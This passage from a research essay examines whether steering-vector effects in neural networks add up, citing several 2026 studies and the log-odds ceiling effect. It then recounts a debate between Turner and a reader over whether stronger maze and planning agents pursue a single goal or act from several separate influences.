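The combined score of 11.2 is exactly additive, but the inventive vector contributed only 0.7 points. If only the larger effect had applied, the score would have been 10.5. A 0.7-point difference for one pair of traits is weak evidence that effects add in general.

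A broader test found that influences clearly did not add up. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the effect of two cues in a prompt with the sum of their separate effects. On average, the joint effect was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum. If one cue alone shifts the model's behaviour by 10 points and the other by 6, the two together would shift it by roughly 10 to 11.5 points instead of 16. The models' activations still reflected both cues. In all 15 combinations of model and cue pair, describing the change in activations when both cues were present required the directions for both individual cues.

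The experiment varied the text instead of editing the activations, which avoids the side effects of an artificial edit. The size of the shortfall still depends on the scale used to measure the effects. Suppose each cue adds 2 to the log-odds of a behaviour that starts at 50%. One cue raises the probability by 38 percentage points and two raise it by 48, which is 37% less than the sum of 76. Effects that add exactly in log-odds can therefore produce a shortfall of this size on any measure with a similar ceiling.

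A study can class two vectors as usable together even if their effects don't add up. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) adds pairs of vectors for personality traits and scores each trait from 0 to 100. It calls a pair constructive if both traits score at least 50 and neither loses more than 20 points compared with its own vector alone. Two traits that fall from 90 to 72 would count as constructive, although each has lost 18 points.

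Several recent methods are based on the premise that simply adding vectors is unreliable. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) argues that one vector can change the activations that the next was designed for, and adapts the vectors in sequence. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues keep the vectors fixed but train a gate for each one that sets its strength based on the model's current activations. The gated vectors outperformed both vectors with constant strengths and prompting.

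This looks much like the additive equation, but the researchers built and trained these gates, so the gates' success doesn't show that the model already had any. The training also adapts the gates to interactions between the vectors. A gate that changes when another vector is active would violate the equation's fourth restriction, that editing one influence must not change the others' contributions.

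### The objection from stronger agents

One reader thought the maze network was too weak to support general conclusions, and asked whether a larger network with a different design could learn an explicit path-finding algorithm. Such an agent might find the cheese far more reliably. The reader expected that at human-level capability, or even below it, describing an agent as pursuing one goal would start to predict its behavior better than describing it as a collection of shards (separate decision influences).

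Turner thought that prediction was wrong and offered to bet against it. He thinks an agent made of shards can still choose actions by modelling their consequences, but he doubts that it searches for the best way to satisfy one objective that stays the same in every situation. He also argued that shards described GPT-4, then a leading language model, better than a single goal did. This was a judgment about GPT-4's behaviour, and he did not measure how its influences combine.

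Turner thought explicit search was almost impossible in a network like the maze agent's, because deep convolutional networks represent it awkwardly. He made an exception for substantially different architectures. The Sokoban network has one, with recurrent layers that extend, compare and abandon paths. It supports the view that other designs can learn to plan, although Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations that represent its plan don't reflect the small penalty for each step in training. The network tends to take shorter routes because they usually connect first.

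The reader also blamed the training levels, predicting that slightly more varied cheese positions, such as some in the bottom-right corner, would produce an agent that nearly always finds the cheese. Turner replied that the sibling networks were trained with different regions and still respond to the cheese vector. Even the n = 15 mouse sometimes goes to the top-right corner, although its training region covers the whole maze in seven of the twelve maze sizes. But he agreed that scattering the cheese over 25 fixed squares throughout the maze might well produce something closer to a general pursuit of cheese. His reply is therefore more convincing for small changes to the region than for a more varied set of positions.

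The two also discussed an experiment with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method that learns a model of its environment. The reader would have bet at even odds that a DreamerV3 agent trained with cheese in the same 5 by 5 region would reach the cheese more than 90% of the time when it could be anywhere in the maze. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. He expected the cheese vector to work on such an agent too, if the agent used the same kind of convolutional network.

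An agent with a high success rate could still have more than one goal. If the cheese contributes 6 to the log-odds and the corner pull subtracts 2, the agent takes the cheese path 98% of the time. Strengthening the corner pull from 2 to 7 would lower that to 27%. An agent without a corner pull could have the same 98% success rate, so telling the two apart would require editing their activations or finding mazes where the corner pull is stronger.
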